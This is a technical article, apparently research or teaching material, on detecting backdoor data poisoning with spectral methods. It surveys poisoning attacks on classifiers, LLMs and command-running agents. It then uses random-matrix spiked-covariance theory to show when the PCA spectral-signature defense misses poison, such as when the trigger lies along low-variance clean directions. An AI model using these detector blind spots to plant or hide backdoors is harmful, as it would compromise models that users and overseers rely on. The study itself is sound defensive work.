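# Detecting poisoned training data when clean data has an uneven spectrum: generalized spiked models and whitening

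## How poisoned samples change the covariance of a model's representations

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who adds or alters a small part of that data can plant a backdoor. The model then gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a particular trigger appears in the input, and otherwise behaves normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a classifier of US street signs, which classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker.

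The attack needs very little poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for agents that run commands on a user's machine, and the backdoor survived further training on clean data only. When the trigger was file paths containing a company's name, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate on ordinary shell tasks was 0.0%.

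A defender who tests such a model on ordinary inputs therefore learns nothing about the backdoor. Spectral detectors instead examine the trained model's internal representations of the training samples. They compute the direction in which these representations vary most and flag the samples that lie furthest out along it. This works when the poison is the main source of variation. But clean data often varies far more in some directions than in others, and then the leading direction may be unrelated to the poison. Understanding when this happens, and what a defender can do about it, requires knowing how poison changes the covariance matrix.

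### Representations as a cloud of points

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each hidden layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The d numbers it outputs are the layer's representation of that input. We can treat them as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, so a training set becomes a cloud of points. In the image experiments in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), d is 4,096 and each class has 5,000 clean points.

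The mean μ gives the center of the cloud, and the covariance matrix gives its shape. For a representation h,

Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ],

where E is the average over the distribution. This is a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates everywhere else. Its use here is that it gives the variance in any direction at all: if u is a vector of length 1, the projections of the points onto u have variance uᵀΣu.

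An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Σv = ℓv. The eigenvalue ℓ equals the variance along v when v has length 1. A covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. If the cloud is an ellipsoid, they are its axes, and the square roots of the eigenvalues are the standard deviations along them. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes these eigenvectors in order, from largest eigenvalue to smallest. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the method as a search for uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance.

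The clean representations have covariance Σ_c, with eigenvalues ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ ≥ … ≥ ℓ_d. These are population eigenvalues, meaning those of the true distribution, and λ denotes their counterparts computed from a finite sample. If all the ℓ_j are equal, Σ_c is a multiple of the identity matrix I and the clean data is isotropic. Otherwise it is anisotropic. A common anisotropic pattern is a power law, in which ℓ_j falls roughly as j^(−a). We write the exponent as a because α denotes the parameter of the quantum-entropy score in SPECTRE, the defense by Hayase and colleagues.

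### The covariance of a mixture

In the simplest image attacks, the attacker stamps a trigger on pictures of one class and relabels them as the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a dirty-label attack, as opposed to a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned pictures keep plausible labels. In both cases, the samples with the target label consist of two groups. A share 1 − ρ is clean, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and a share ρ is poisoned, with mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p. The difference between their means is Δ = μ_p − μ_c.

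The share that matters is the share within the group under examination. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, has ten classes of 5,000 training pictures, so 250 poisoned pictures are about 0.5% of the whole set but 250/5,250, or 4.8%, of the target class. (Hayase and colleagues divide by the clean pictures alone and write ε = 5% for the same attack.)

The mean of the mixture is μ_c + ρΔ, a little way from the clean center toward the poison. Measured from there, a clean point's deviation is its deviation from its own mean minus ρΔ, and a poisoned point's deviation is its deviation from its own mean plus (1 − ρ)Δ. Squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish and leave

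clean group: Σ_c + ρ²ΔΔᵀ

poisoned group: Σ_p + (1 − ρ)²ΔΔᵀ.

Weight these by 1 − ρ and ρ and add them up. The coefficient of ΔΔᵀ is (1 − ρ)ρ² + ρ(1 − ρ)², which simplifies to ρ(1 − ρ), so the covariance of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ρ)Σ_c + ρΣ_p + ρ(1 − ρ)ΔΔᵀ.

Suppose both groups have the same covariance. Then the first two terms collapse into Σ_c, and with u for the unit vector along Δ,

Σ = Σ_c + θuuᵀ, where θ = ρ(1 − ρ)|Δ|².

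The matrix uuᵀ has rank one and sends every vector perpendicular to u to zero. So the poison adds variance θ along the line joining the two means and none in any perpendicular direction. For small ρ, θ is proportional to the number of poisoned samples and to the square of the distance between the means, so an attacker weakens the signal about as much by halving the number of poisoned samples as by dividing that distance by 1.4.

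This term is small at the poisoning rates used in recent attacks. At ρ = 4.8%, the factor ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.045, so poisoned samples whose mean is ten clean standard deviations from the clean mean add about 4.5 times the clean variance. At ρ = 0.1%, the rate Hu and colleagues used, the same separation would add only 0.1 times the clean variance if a defender pooled representations from the whole corpus.

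The equal-covariance assumption simplifies the formula and is fairly harmless. If it fails, the formula gains a term ρ(Σ_p − Σ_c), which is small when ρ is small unless the poisoned representations are very spread out. An attack with several different triggers matters more. Each trigger produces its own poisoned group with its own mean, so the covariance gains several smaller terms in different directions instead of one term of size θ.

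### The PCA defense

If the clean representations have variance σ² in every direction, the mixture has variance σ² + θ along u and σ² in every direction perpendicular to it. The top eigenvector is then exactly the direction of the poison, and we can compute it without knowing the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) built a defense on this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They called the trace that poison leaves in the covariance a spectral signature, and Hayase and colleagues later named the method the PCA defense. It takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples as input and runs as follows.

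1. Train the network on the suspect data, and record a hidden layer's representation of every training sample.
2. For each label, take the samples that carry it and subtract their mean.
3. Compute the top eigenvector v of their covariance (in practice, the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centered representations).
4. Give each sample the score (v · (h − μ̂))², where μ̂ is the mean from step 2. This is its squared distance from the center along v.
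5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the bound on the poisons, and retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin, but it also causes the procedure to discard clean samples. When the defender expects 250 poisoned samples, the procedure discards 375 samples per label, so the target class loses at least 125 clean ones. The procedure also discards 375 samples from each of the other nine classes, because the defender does not know which label the attacker chose.

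Step 1 matters because the same procedure failed when Tran and colleagues tried it on raw pixels. Natural images vary so much that a few altered pixels make no visible difference to the covariance. Training a network makes the trigger's effect larger relative to this variation. The trigger alone predicts the target label, so training strengthens the features that respond to it, and in the later layers the representations of poisoned samples are well separated from those of clean ones.

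The measurements closely resemble what the formula predicts. For clean bird pictures, the three largest singular values of the representations were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. Adding poisoned airplanes labeled as birds changed them to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. A new value appeared at the top, and the old first and second values each moved down a place with little change in size, as expected if the poison adds a single direction with a larger singular value than any in the clean data. The same happened with cats and poisoned cars, where 1,017, 892 and 878 became 1,884, 1,031 and 914. In most runs, the defense left few or no poisoned pictures, and the backdoor was usually gone after retraining.

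The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) repeats the method's premise that a trigger creates a dominant direction in the covariance of the features.

### When the clean cloud is long and thin

That premise is an assumption about the clean data as much as about the poison. The top eigenvector of Σ_c + θuuᵀ points toward the poison only if the total variance in that direction, clean plus added, exceeds the variance in every other direction. Tran and colleagues wrote that their method needs the difference between clean and poisoned representations to be much larger than the differences among clean ones. They tested this by merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets" to make the clean data more varied, and the defense still removed every poisoned car from that class. This is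 somewhat reassuring, but merging two classes is only one way to increase the clean variance in some directions, and the poison's signal in these runs was strong enough to be detected despite the added variation.

Their theorem makes the dependence explicit. It guarantees that projection onto the top eigenvector separates the groups if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ρ,

where σ² has to bound the variance of both groups in every direction. With a shared covariance the smallest valid σ² is ℓ₁, the largest clean eigenvalue. Multiplying through by ρ(1 − ρ) turns the condition into θ ≥ 6(1 − ρ)ℓ₁. The constant 6 is loose, as Tran and colleagues say themselves, and the condition is sufficient rather than necessary. But it contains ℓ₁ and makes no reference to the clean variance along Δ, which is what determines whether the two groups actually overlap in that direction.

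A two-dimensional example is enough to show the problem. Suppose the clean points form an elongated horizontal cloud, with standard deviation 10 along its length and 1 across it. The poisoned samples, which make up 50 of the 1,000 points, form a cloud of the same shape and orientation 6 units above the first. The two clouds look clearly separate on a plot, and a horizontal line halfway between them would put about one of the 1,000 points on the wrong side.

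The PCA defense cannot detect the poison here. Since θ = 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71, the poison raises the variance across the cigar from 1 to 2.71, while the variance along it stays at 100. The top eigenvector therefore lies along the cigar, where poisoned and clean points have the same distribution, so the scores cannot separate them. Removing the 75 highest-scoring points would catch about four poisons, no more than random removal would, and would discard 71 clean samples. The top eigenvector would switch to the short axis only if θ exceeded 99, which would require the second cigar to sit nearly 46 units above the first. If the clean cloud had been round, with variance 1 in both directions, the original 6 units would have been more than enough.

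The displacement doesn't have to be exactly perpendicular for the example to hold. If the poison is shifted 6 units along the cigar as well as 6 across, the top eigenvector tilts by about one degree. The poisoned points then sit 0.6 standard deviations off-center along the axis that the defense uses, still thoroughly mixed with the clean ones.

Statisticians who work on clustering have known about this failure for decades. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) describes an example Chang published in 1983, a 15-dimensional mixture in which the first two principal components show no clusters and the last component is needed to find them. In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, Brubaker and Vempala (2008) treat the high-dimensional version, two "parallel pancakes", as the representative hard case. The pancakes are wide in every direction but one and are separated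 along that narrow direction. Brubaker and Vempala point out that earlier guarantees for spectral methods require a separation that grows with the pancakes' width, which is unrelated to the distance between them.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect backdoors to lie along directions in which clean data varies little. It models poisoned data as two Gaussian clouds with a common covariance and proves that, for a linear classifier with squared loss, a trigger of fixed strength does the most damage along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, because the clean data has little signal there to counteract it. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a deep network, low-variance trigger directions again gave the most effective attacks. However, this covariance is that of the input images, and a network may stretch the trigger's direction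 considerably before it reaches a hidden layer. Hayase and colleagues studied hidden representations directly and report that the direction separating poisoned from clean data commonly has low variance, which made the PCA defense fail under most of the attacks they tried.

A defender can rescale the axes until the cigar-shaped clean cloud is round, an operation known as whitening, and then look for the top eigenvector again. This requires an estimate of the clean covariance. Even without whitening, detection is harder than the arithmetic above implies, because that arithmetic uses the true covariance of the mixture, which the defender has to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions and some 5,000 samples, the estimated eigenvalues can be far from the true ones.

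## How a true eigenvalue becomes a sample eigenvalue when the clean covariance is not the identity

The error in the estimated eigenvalues disappears if the dimension d stays fixed while the number of samples n grows. If d and n are comparable, the error persists however large both are, and its size depends on the aspect ratio y = d/n. For the poisoned CIFAR-10 class, with 5,250 samples in 4,096 dimensions, y is 0.78. Random matrix theory gives the exact relationship between true and sample eigenvalues in the limit where d and n go to infinity together with y fixed. The oldest results are for isotropic clean data.

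### Isotropic clean data

Suppose there is no poison and the clean representations have variance 1 in every direction, so that every population eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues still spread out. With nearly as many directions as samples, some directions have far more variance in the sample than others purely by chance, and an eigenvalue computation picks out exactly those. Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting distribution in 1967. For y ≤ 1 its density is

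f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πyλ), with λ₋ = (1 − √y)² and λ₊ = (1 + √y)²,

between λ₋ and λ₊, and zero elsewhere. (For y > 1 a fraction 1 − 1/y of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because n samples span at most n dimensions.) This range is the bulk. At y = 0.78 it runs from 0.014 to 3.55, so a direction with three times the average variance is no evidence of anything.

Poison changes one population eigenvalue from 1 to ℓ = 1 + θ. Johnstone proposed this kind of model in 2001: all population eigenvalues equal 1 except for a fixed number of spikes. Baik and Silverstein (2005), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out where the sample counterpart of each spike ends up. For a spike above 1,

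λ → ℓ + yℓ/(ℓ − 1) if ℓ > 1 + √y,

λ → (1 + √y)² if ℓ ≤ 1 + √y.

A spike above the threshold produces one sample eigenvalue outside the bulk, at a predictable value always larger than ℓ, while one below it only produces a sample eigenvalue at the edge of the bulk, where there would be one even without the spike. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché had already found the threshold for complex Gaussian data, and this change in behavior is often called the BBP transition after them.

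Baik and Silverstein's assumptions are fairly mild. Each sample has the form Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent and identically distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment, but need not be Gaussian. The ratio y can be above or below 1. The limits are accurate at moderate sizes. For 2,000 Gaussian samples in 1,000 dimensions with spikes at 3 and 4, the formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and their simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59. A simulation with 200 samples in 100 dimensions gave 3.55 and 4.66.

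For a poisoned class, the condition ℓ > 1 + √y says that θ has to exceed √y times the clean variance. With 250 poisons among 5,250 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the means must be at least 4.4 clean standard deviations apart. With k poisons and small ρ, θ is about k|Δ|²/n, so the condition becomes

k|Δ|² > √(dn)

in units where the clean variance is 1. The right side grows with n. So if the attacker's k is fixed, additional clean data makes the poison harder to detect: with ten times as many samples in the class and the same 250 poisons, the necessary distance rises from 4.4 to 7.7 standard deviations. This is bad news given the finding of Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough at every scale.

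It helps to see where the extra term yℓ/(ℓ − 1) comes from. Choose coordinates so that the first axis points along the spike. Let s be the sample variance of the first coordinate, c the vector of its sample covariances with the other coordinates, and S′ the sample covariance matrix of those others. Any sample eigenvalue λ outside the bulk then satisfies

λ = s + cᵀ(λI − S′)⁻¹c.

The first term converges to ℓ. The true covariances that c estimates are all zero, and each entry of c has variance of only ℓ/n. But c has about d entries, so its squared length is about yℓ, which does not vanish. The sample eigenvector can tilt toward these chance correlations, which increases the sample variance along it. Replacing the eigenvalues of S′ with the Marchenko–Pastur law and solving for λ gives Baik and Silverstein's formula.

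### Fluctuations and angles

In *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, Paul (2007) independently obtained some of the same limits for Gaussian data with y < 1 and added two results that matter for detection.

One concerns random fluctuations. If a spike above the threshold has multiplicity one, its sample eigenvalue is asymptotically Gaussian around the limit, with variance

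2ℓ²(1 − y/(ℓ − 1)²)/n.

The variance shrinks as the spike approaches the threshold from above, but the distance to the bulk shrinks faster. For ℓ = 4, y = 0.5 and n = 2,000, the standard deviation is 0.12, so the simulated eigenvalue of 4.59 is within one standard deviation of the predicted 4.67. *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) extended the result to non-Gaussian data and to repeated spikes, whose sample eigenvalues have a joint limit that is generally not Gaussian.

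The other result concerns eigenvectors, which matter more to a detector, because the PCA defense scores samples along an eigenvector and makes no use of the eigenvalue itself. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, state it in a convenient form. The squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true one converges to

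(1 − y/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + y/(ℓ − 1)) if ℓ > 1 + √y,

and to 0 otherwise. Below the threshold, then, the top sample eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to the direction of the poison, and a defender who projects onto it learns nothing.

Just past the threshold, the defender gets only a rough estimate of the right direction, and it improves as the means move further apart. With 250 poisons among 5,250 samples in 4,096 isotropic dimensions, the bulk ends at 3.55. If the means are 4 standard deviations apart, there is no outlier and the squared cosine is 0. At 5 standard deviations there is an outlier just past the bulk, at 3.60, but the squared cosine is only 0.23, an angle of 61 degrees. At 10 the outlier is at 6.49 and the squared cosine is 0.82.

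The theory assumes data of the form Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are identically distributed. Poisoned data does not quite fit this form because it is a mixture of two clouds, so its distribution along Δ has two humps. The version in Bai and Yao's central limit paper covers this case, since it allows the spike coordinates any distribution with a finite fourth moment, as long as they are independent of the remaining coordinates. Two Gaussian clouds with the same isotropic covariance satisfy this condition exactly. Real representations satisfy it only approximately, because they are outputs of a nonlinear function and their coordinates can be dependent even when they are uncorrelated.

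The more serious restriction is on the clean data. Baik and Silverstein's paper and Paul's both assume that all but a fixed number of the covariance's eigenvalues equal 1 as d grows. Rescaling extends the results to any multiple of the identity, and a few large clean eigenvalues can be treated as additional spikes. But if clean variance changes gradually over hundreds or thousands of directions, the eigenvalues have no common value that rescaling could set to 1, and both the bulk and the threshold change.

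### Any clean spectrum

Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit Theorems for Sample Eigenvalues in a Generalized Spiked Population Model*, removed this restriction by allowing the non-spike eigenvalues to have any limiting distribution H. An integral over dH(t) is then an average over the clean eigenvalues t. In the isotropic case, H is a point mass at 1. Bai and Yao keep the earlier assumptions about the entries of z and assume that d/n converges to y, the largest population eigenvalue stays bounded, and the non-spike eigenvalues converge to the support of H, the set of values where H has mass. A generalized spike is any population eigenvalue outside that support. It can lie above all the clean eigenvalues, below them, or in a gap between them.

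The central object is the function

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + yℓ ∫ t/(ℓ − t) dH(t),

whose derivative is

ψ′(ℓ) = 1 − y ∫ t²/(ℓ − t)² dH(t).

Bai and Yao call a spike ℓ distant if ψ′(ℓ) > 0 and close if ψ′(ℓ) ≤ 0. The sample eigenvalue of a distant spike converges to ψ(ℓ), which lies outside the bulk, while that of a close spike ends up in the bulk or at its edge.

Each clean eigenvalue t contributes a term to ψ that raises the sample eigenvalue if t is smaller than ℓ and lowers it if t is larger. So a spike in a gap between clean eigenvalues can have a sample eigenvalue below its true value, which is impossible for a spike above all the clean eigenvalues. In ψ′, every clean eigenvalue subtracts from 1 an amount proportional to (t/(ℓ − t))², whether t is above or below ℓ, and this works against separation. The amount grows as t approaches ℓ, so a large group of clean directions with variance near ℓ prevents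 the spike from separating.

The isotropic case is a quick check. With all of H at t = 1,

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + yℓ/(ℓ − 1) and ψ′(ℓ) = 1 − y/(ℓ − 1)².

The first expression is Baik and Silverstein's limit. The second is positive exactly when |ℓ − 1| > √y, which for ℓ > 1 means ℓ > 1 + √y. Putting ℓ = 1 + √y into ψ gives (1 + √y)², the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

### Why the sign of the slope decides

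The argument starts from an equation that Marchenko and Pastur derived for a general H. Consider the n × n matrix of inner products between samples, divided by n, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the sample covariance. Let m(z) be the average of 1/(x − z) over its eigenvalues x. In the limit,

z = −1/m + y ∫ t/(1 + tm) dH(t).

Substitute m = −1/ℓ and the right side becomes ψ(ℓ). So ψ is the Marchenko–Pastur equation written in terms of a population eigenvalue.

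For real z outside the bulk, m(z) is real and increases with z, because every term 1/(x − z) does. Hence ℓ = −1/m also increases with z. Since ψ is the inverse of this map, it increases at every ℓ that corresponds to a point outside the bulk. Silverstein and Choi proved the converse: if ℓ is outside the support of H and ψ′(ℓ) > 0, then ψ(ℓ) is outside the bulk. We can therefore find the bulk for any clean spectrum by plotting ψ and marking the intervals where it rises. The values ψ takes there are the gaps, and the bulk is what remains.

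The argument also uses the exact separation theorem, which Bai and Silverstein proved in 1999. For large n, an interval inside one of these gaps contains no sample eigenvalues, and the number of sample eigenvalues above it equals the number of population eigenvalues above the matching population interval.

Suppose a single spike ℓ has ψ′(ℓ) > 0 and r population eigenvalues lie above it. A short interval just above ℓ contains no population eigenvalues, so ψ maps it to an interval that contains no sample eigenvalues and has exactly r of them above it. A short interval just below ℓ also maps to an empty interval, but with r + 1 sample eigenvalues above it. The sample eigenvalue of rank r + 1 must therefore lie between the two empty intervals. Choosing the original intervals closer to ℓ brings the empty ones closer to ψ(ℓ), so this sample eigenvalue converges to ψ(ℓ). The spike is one of d eigenvalues,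 so at any fixed distance from ℓ it contributes only a term of order 1/d to the average in ψ′, and this term vanishes in the limit.

The sample eigenvalue of a close spike converges to the nearest edge of the bulk if ψ increases somewhere in the same gap of H. If ψ increases nowhere in that gap, the bulk has no corresponding gap, and the sample eigenvalue converges to a point inside the bulk, at the quantile given by the fraction of clean eigenvalues below the spike.

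Bai and Yao simulated an example with both distant and close spikes. A third of the clean eigenvalues are at 1, a third at 4 and a third at 10, with y = 0.3, and the spikes are at 15, 6, 2 and 0.5. The bulk consists of two intervals, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.00. The spike at 15 goes to 18.65 and the one at 0.5 goes to 0.29. The clean eigenvalues at 4 and 10 lower the spike at 2 more than those at 1 raise it, so it goes to 1.55, in the narrow gap between the intervals. The spike at 6 is close and does not separate from the upper interval, although it is well away from both 4 and 10. Its derivative, ψ′(6) = −0.03, is just below zero, and at y = 0.29 the spike would have been distant.

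### A clean spectrum with two levels

A simpler spectrum shows what this does to the PCA defense. Let 90% of the clean eigenvalues equal 1 and 10% equal 10, with y = 0.5. For concreteness, take 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, so that 900 clean directions have variance 1 and 100 have variance 10. Then

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + 0.45ℓ/(ℓ − 1) + 0.5ℓ/(ℓ − 10),

ψ′(ℓ) = 1 − 0.45/(ℓ − 1)² − 5/(ℓ − 10)².

The slope of ψ is positive for ℓ below 0.31, between 1.70 and 7.75, and above 12.24. Applying ψ to these endpoints gives a bulk in two pieces, from 0.09 to 2.69 and from 6.54 to 15.46. The clean directions with variance 10 produce sample eigenvalues as high as 15.46 even without poison.

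Now add a poison term θ = 3 along a direction of clean variance 1. The population eigenvalue is ℓ = 4 and the sample eigenvalue is near

4 + 0.45 × 4/3 − 0.5 × 4/6 = 4.27.

The poison's sample eigenvalue is alone in the gap between 2.69 and 6.54, plainly visible on a plot of the spectrum. But 100 sample eigenvalues are larger, so the PCA defense would have to examine the 101st eigenvector to find the poison. It uses only the first, whose eigenvalue is near 15.46 and is unrelated to the poison.

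Add the same θ along a direction of clean variance 10 and the result is quite different. The population eigenvalue is ℓ = 13, above the threshold of 12.24, and the sample eigenvalue is near

13 + 0.45 × 13/12 + 0.5 × 13/3 = 15.65.

This is now the largest eigenvalue, but it exceeds the edge of the bulk by only 0.19. For Gaussian data, Bai and Yao's central limit theorem for the generalized model gives a variance of 2ℓ²ψ′(ℓ)/n, so the standard deviation at n = 2,000 is 0.27. That is larger than the gap, so a defender with 2,000 samples could not reliably distinguish this outlier from the bulk. For the spike at 4, the standard deviation is 0.11, and the nearest edge is about 14 standard deviations away.

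The sample eigenvector is likewise a good estimate of the poison's direction when the poison is in the gap and a poor one when it is at the top. *Asymptotics of empirical eigen-structure for high dimensional sample covariance matrices* (Ding, 2017) proves that the squared cosine between the sample and population eigenvectors of a distant spike converges to ℓψ′(ℓ)/ψ(ℓ), which reduces to the formula in Johnstone and Yang when the clean data is isotropic. This limit is 0.76 for the spike at 4, which is in the gap, and 0.37 for the spike at 13, which is at the top.

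As with the cigar-shaped cloud, the poison that PCA misses is the easier of the two to separate. With a poison share of 4.8%, θ = 3 corresponds to a distance of 8.1 between the means. That is 8.1 standard deviations along a direction of variance 1, so a threshold halfway between the means would separate the groups almost perfectly. Along a direction of variance 10, it is 2.6 standard deviations, and the groups overlap.

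A stronger poison is not always more visible either. The table shows what happens to a poison along a variance-1 direction as θ grows.

| θ | Population eigenvalue ℓ | Slope ψ′(ℓ) | Limit of the sample eigenvalue | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.87 | 2.69 | top edge of the lower piece |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 4.27 | alone in the gap |
| 8 | 9 | −4.01 | 6.54 | bottom edge of the upper piece |
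| 10 | 11 | −4.00 | 15.46 | top edge of the upper piece |
| 12 | 13 | 0.44 | 15.65 | above the whole bulk |

Poison with θ between 6.75 and 11.24 produces no outlier, even though weaker poison would produce one in the gap. It produces the top eigenvalue only when θ > 11.24. If every clean direction had variance 1, θ > 0.71 would be enough at the same y. So when a tenth of the directions have ten times the variance, the PCA defense needs a signal 16 times as strong, or four times the distance between the means. Part of this increase would occur even with the exact covariance, since θ would have to exceed 9 for ℓ to pass the clean eigenvalues at 10. The rest comes from estimating the covariance from a finite sample.

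### Poison that is not aligned with an eigenvector

So far we have assumed that the poison direction u is an eigenvector of Σ_c. An attacker has no reason to choose such a direction, and in general u has components along many eigenvectors. In that case, we first find the population eigenvalues of Σ_c + θuuᵀ and then apply ψ to them.

Let v be an eigenvector of the poisoned covariance with eigenvalue ℓ, where ℓ is not an eigenvalue of Σ_c. Then (Σ_c + θuuᵀ)v = ℓv, which rearranges to

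v = θ(uᵀv)(ℓI − Σ_c)⁻¹u.

Multiply both sides by uᵀ and cancel uᵀv, which cannot be zero here. Writing the inverse in terms of the clean eigenvalues ℓ_j and eigenvectors v_j gives

1 = θ Σ_j (v_jᵀu)²/(ℓ − ℓ_j).

The sum runs over all d clean eigenvectors. Each (v_jᵀu)² is the share of u's squared length along v_j, so these shares add up to 1. If u is a clean eigenvector, only one term is nonzero and the equation gives ℓ = ℓ_j + θ, as before. Otherwise, among the clean eigenvalues whose eigenvectors have a nonzero component along u, there is one solution between each neighboring pair and one above the largest. The poison raises several eigenvalues at once, and the increases add up to θ.

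In the two-level example, let w be the share of u's squared length in the variance-10 directions. The equation becomes

1 = θ[(1 − w)/(ℓ − 1) + w/(ℓ − 10)],

which has two solutions. For θ = 3 and w = 0.5 they are 2.26 and 11.74. A single poison has produced two spikes, with its variance of 3 split into 1.26 and 1.74. The upper one is below the threshold of 12.24, so its sample eigenvalue disappears at the edge of the bulk. The lower one is distant and has a sample eigenvalue near 2.92, not far above the lower piece of the bulk. Compared with the aligned cases, the poison is less visible both in the gap and at the top.

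At θ = 3, the poison can produce the top eigenvalue only if more than 68% of u's squared length lies in the variance-10 directions. A random direction has about 10% there, because these directions make up 10% of the dimensions. With such a u, the true covariance has spikes at 3.58 and 10.42. The first produces a sample eigenvalue near 3.93, in the gap between the two bulks of clean eigenvalues, and the second produces no sample eigenvalue outside the bulks.

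The eigenvector of each spike also differs from u. By the formula for v, its component along v_j is proportional to (v_jᵀu)/(ℓ − ℓ_j), which gives more weight to clean eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to ℓ. In the case w = 0.5, the eigenvector for the spike at 2.26 has 97% of its squared length in the variance-1 directions, so it points mainly along the low-variance part of the displacement, where the two groups are furthest apart in standard deviations.

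### Later extensions

Bai and Yao's model puts the spikes in a separate block of the covariance matrix. For Gaussian data this loses no generality, because rotating the coordinates can always produce such a block. For other data it is an assumption that a poison direction spread over many coordinates may well violate. *Generalized Four Moment Theorem and an Application to CLT for Spiked Eigenvalues* (Jiang and Bai, 2018) proves a central limit theorem for the spiked eigenvalues of general covariance matrices. *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for eigenvectors, without the block structure. It also allows spikes that grow without bound as d increases, which is useful if the largest clean eigenvalues of a network keep growing with its width. The condition for separation is still ψ′ > 0.

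The formula for ψ uses H, which is a limit as the dimension grows, but real networks have finitely many dimensions. Ding therefore replaces the integral with an average over the actual d population eigenvalues, as do Pu and colleagues. Pu and colleagues point out that convergence to H can be very slow, so using the limit would introduce an error larger than the random fluctuations. A defender still has to obtain the list of clean eigenvalues.

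Ding allows the bulk to have several pieces, with spikes in the gaps between them, and gives error rates. The sample eigenvalue of a distant spike lies within roughly n^(−1/2) of its predicted position, and that of a close spike within roughly n^(−2/3) of the edge. The remaining sample eigenvalues barely move. If the spikes are well away from the threshold, each of the others differs by only about 1/n from an eigenvalue the same data would have had without spikes. Even a defender who knows what the clean spectrum should look like would therefore find little trace, in the positions of the eigenvalues, of a poison whose eigenvalue does not separate from the bulk. These results require the clean eigenvalues to stay away from zero, which may not hold for hidden layers with many nearly inactive directions.

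The results above assume independent samples. *Local Law and Outlier Eigenvalues of Spiked Separable Covariance Matrices* (2026) studies data with correlations between samples as well as between features. It gives a threshold for each covariance matrix, and a spike above the threshold in either one produces an outlier. A training set with many near-duplicates could therefore plausibly have outliers unrelated to poison, which could cause false alarms.

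The gap in the two-level example also depends on having enough samples. The slope ψ′ is positive somewhere between 1 and 10 only if y is below 2.67. With 4,096 dimensions, the gap closes once there are fewer than about 1,540 samples, and the sample eigenvalue of a poison with ℓ = 4 then falls inside a single bulk. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (Seo, 2026) proves a general version of this for d growing as a power of n greater than 1. If the clean eigenvalues stay between fixed positive bounds, the nonzero sample eigenvalues form one bulk whatever the clean spectrum looks like. A spike has to be of order √(d/n) to separate from that bulk. Even then, the squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true one is only of order √(n/d), so the outlier is evidence of a spike but gives little information about its direction.

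At the opposite extreme, when n is much larger than d, y approaches 0 and ψ(ℓ) approaches ℓ. Every spike then separates, as *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes for the isotropic case. The PCA defense would still fail. In the two-level example with unlimited samples and the same poison share, the upper piece of the bulk shrinks to the single value 10 and the poison's eigenvalue moves from 4.27 to 4, still below all of the high-variance clean directions. A defender could search the gaps in the spectrum instead of its top, but a clean power-law spectrum has gaps wide enough to help only among its few largest eigenvalues.

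## Power-law spectra and the natural outliers that hide a poison

The two-level spectrum is convenient because a wide gap separates its levels. The eigenvalues of trained networks usually fall much more smoothly, with the jth largest roughly proportional to j^(−a). Most clean directions then have neighbors with nearly the same variance, and the number of clean directions with more variance than a given poison depends on the exponent a.

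### Measured exponents

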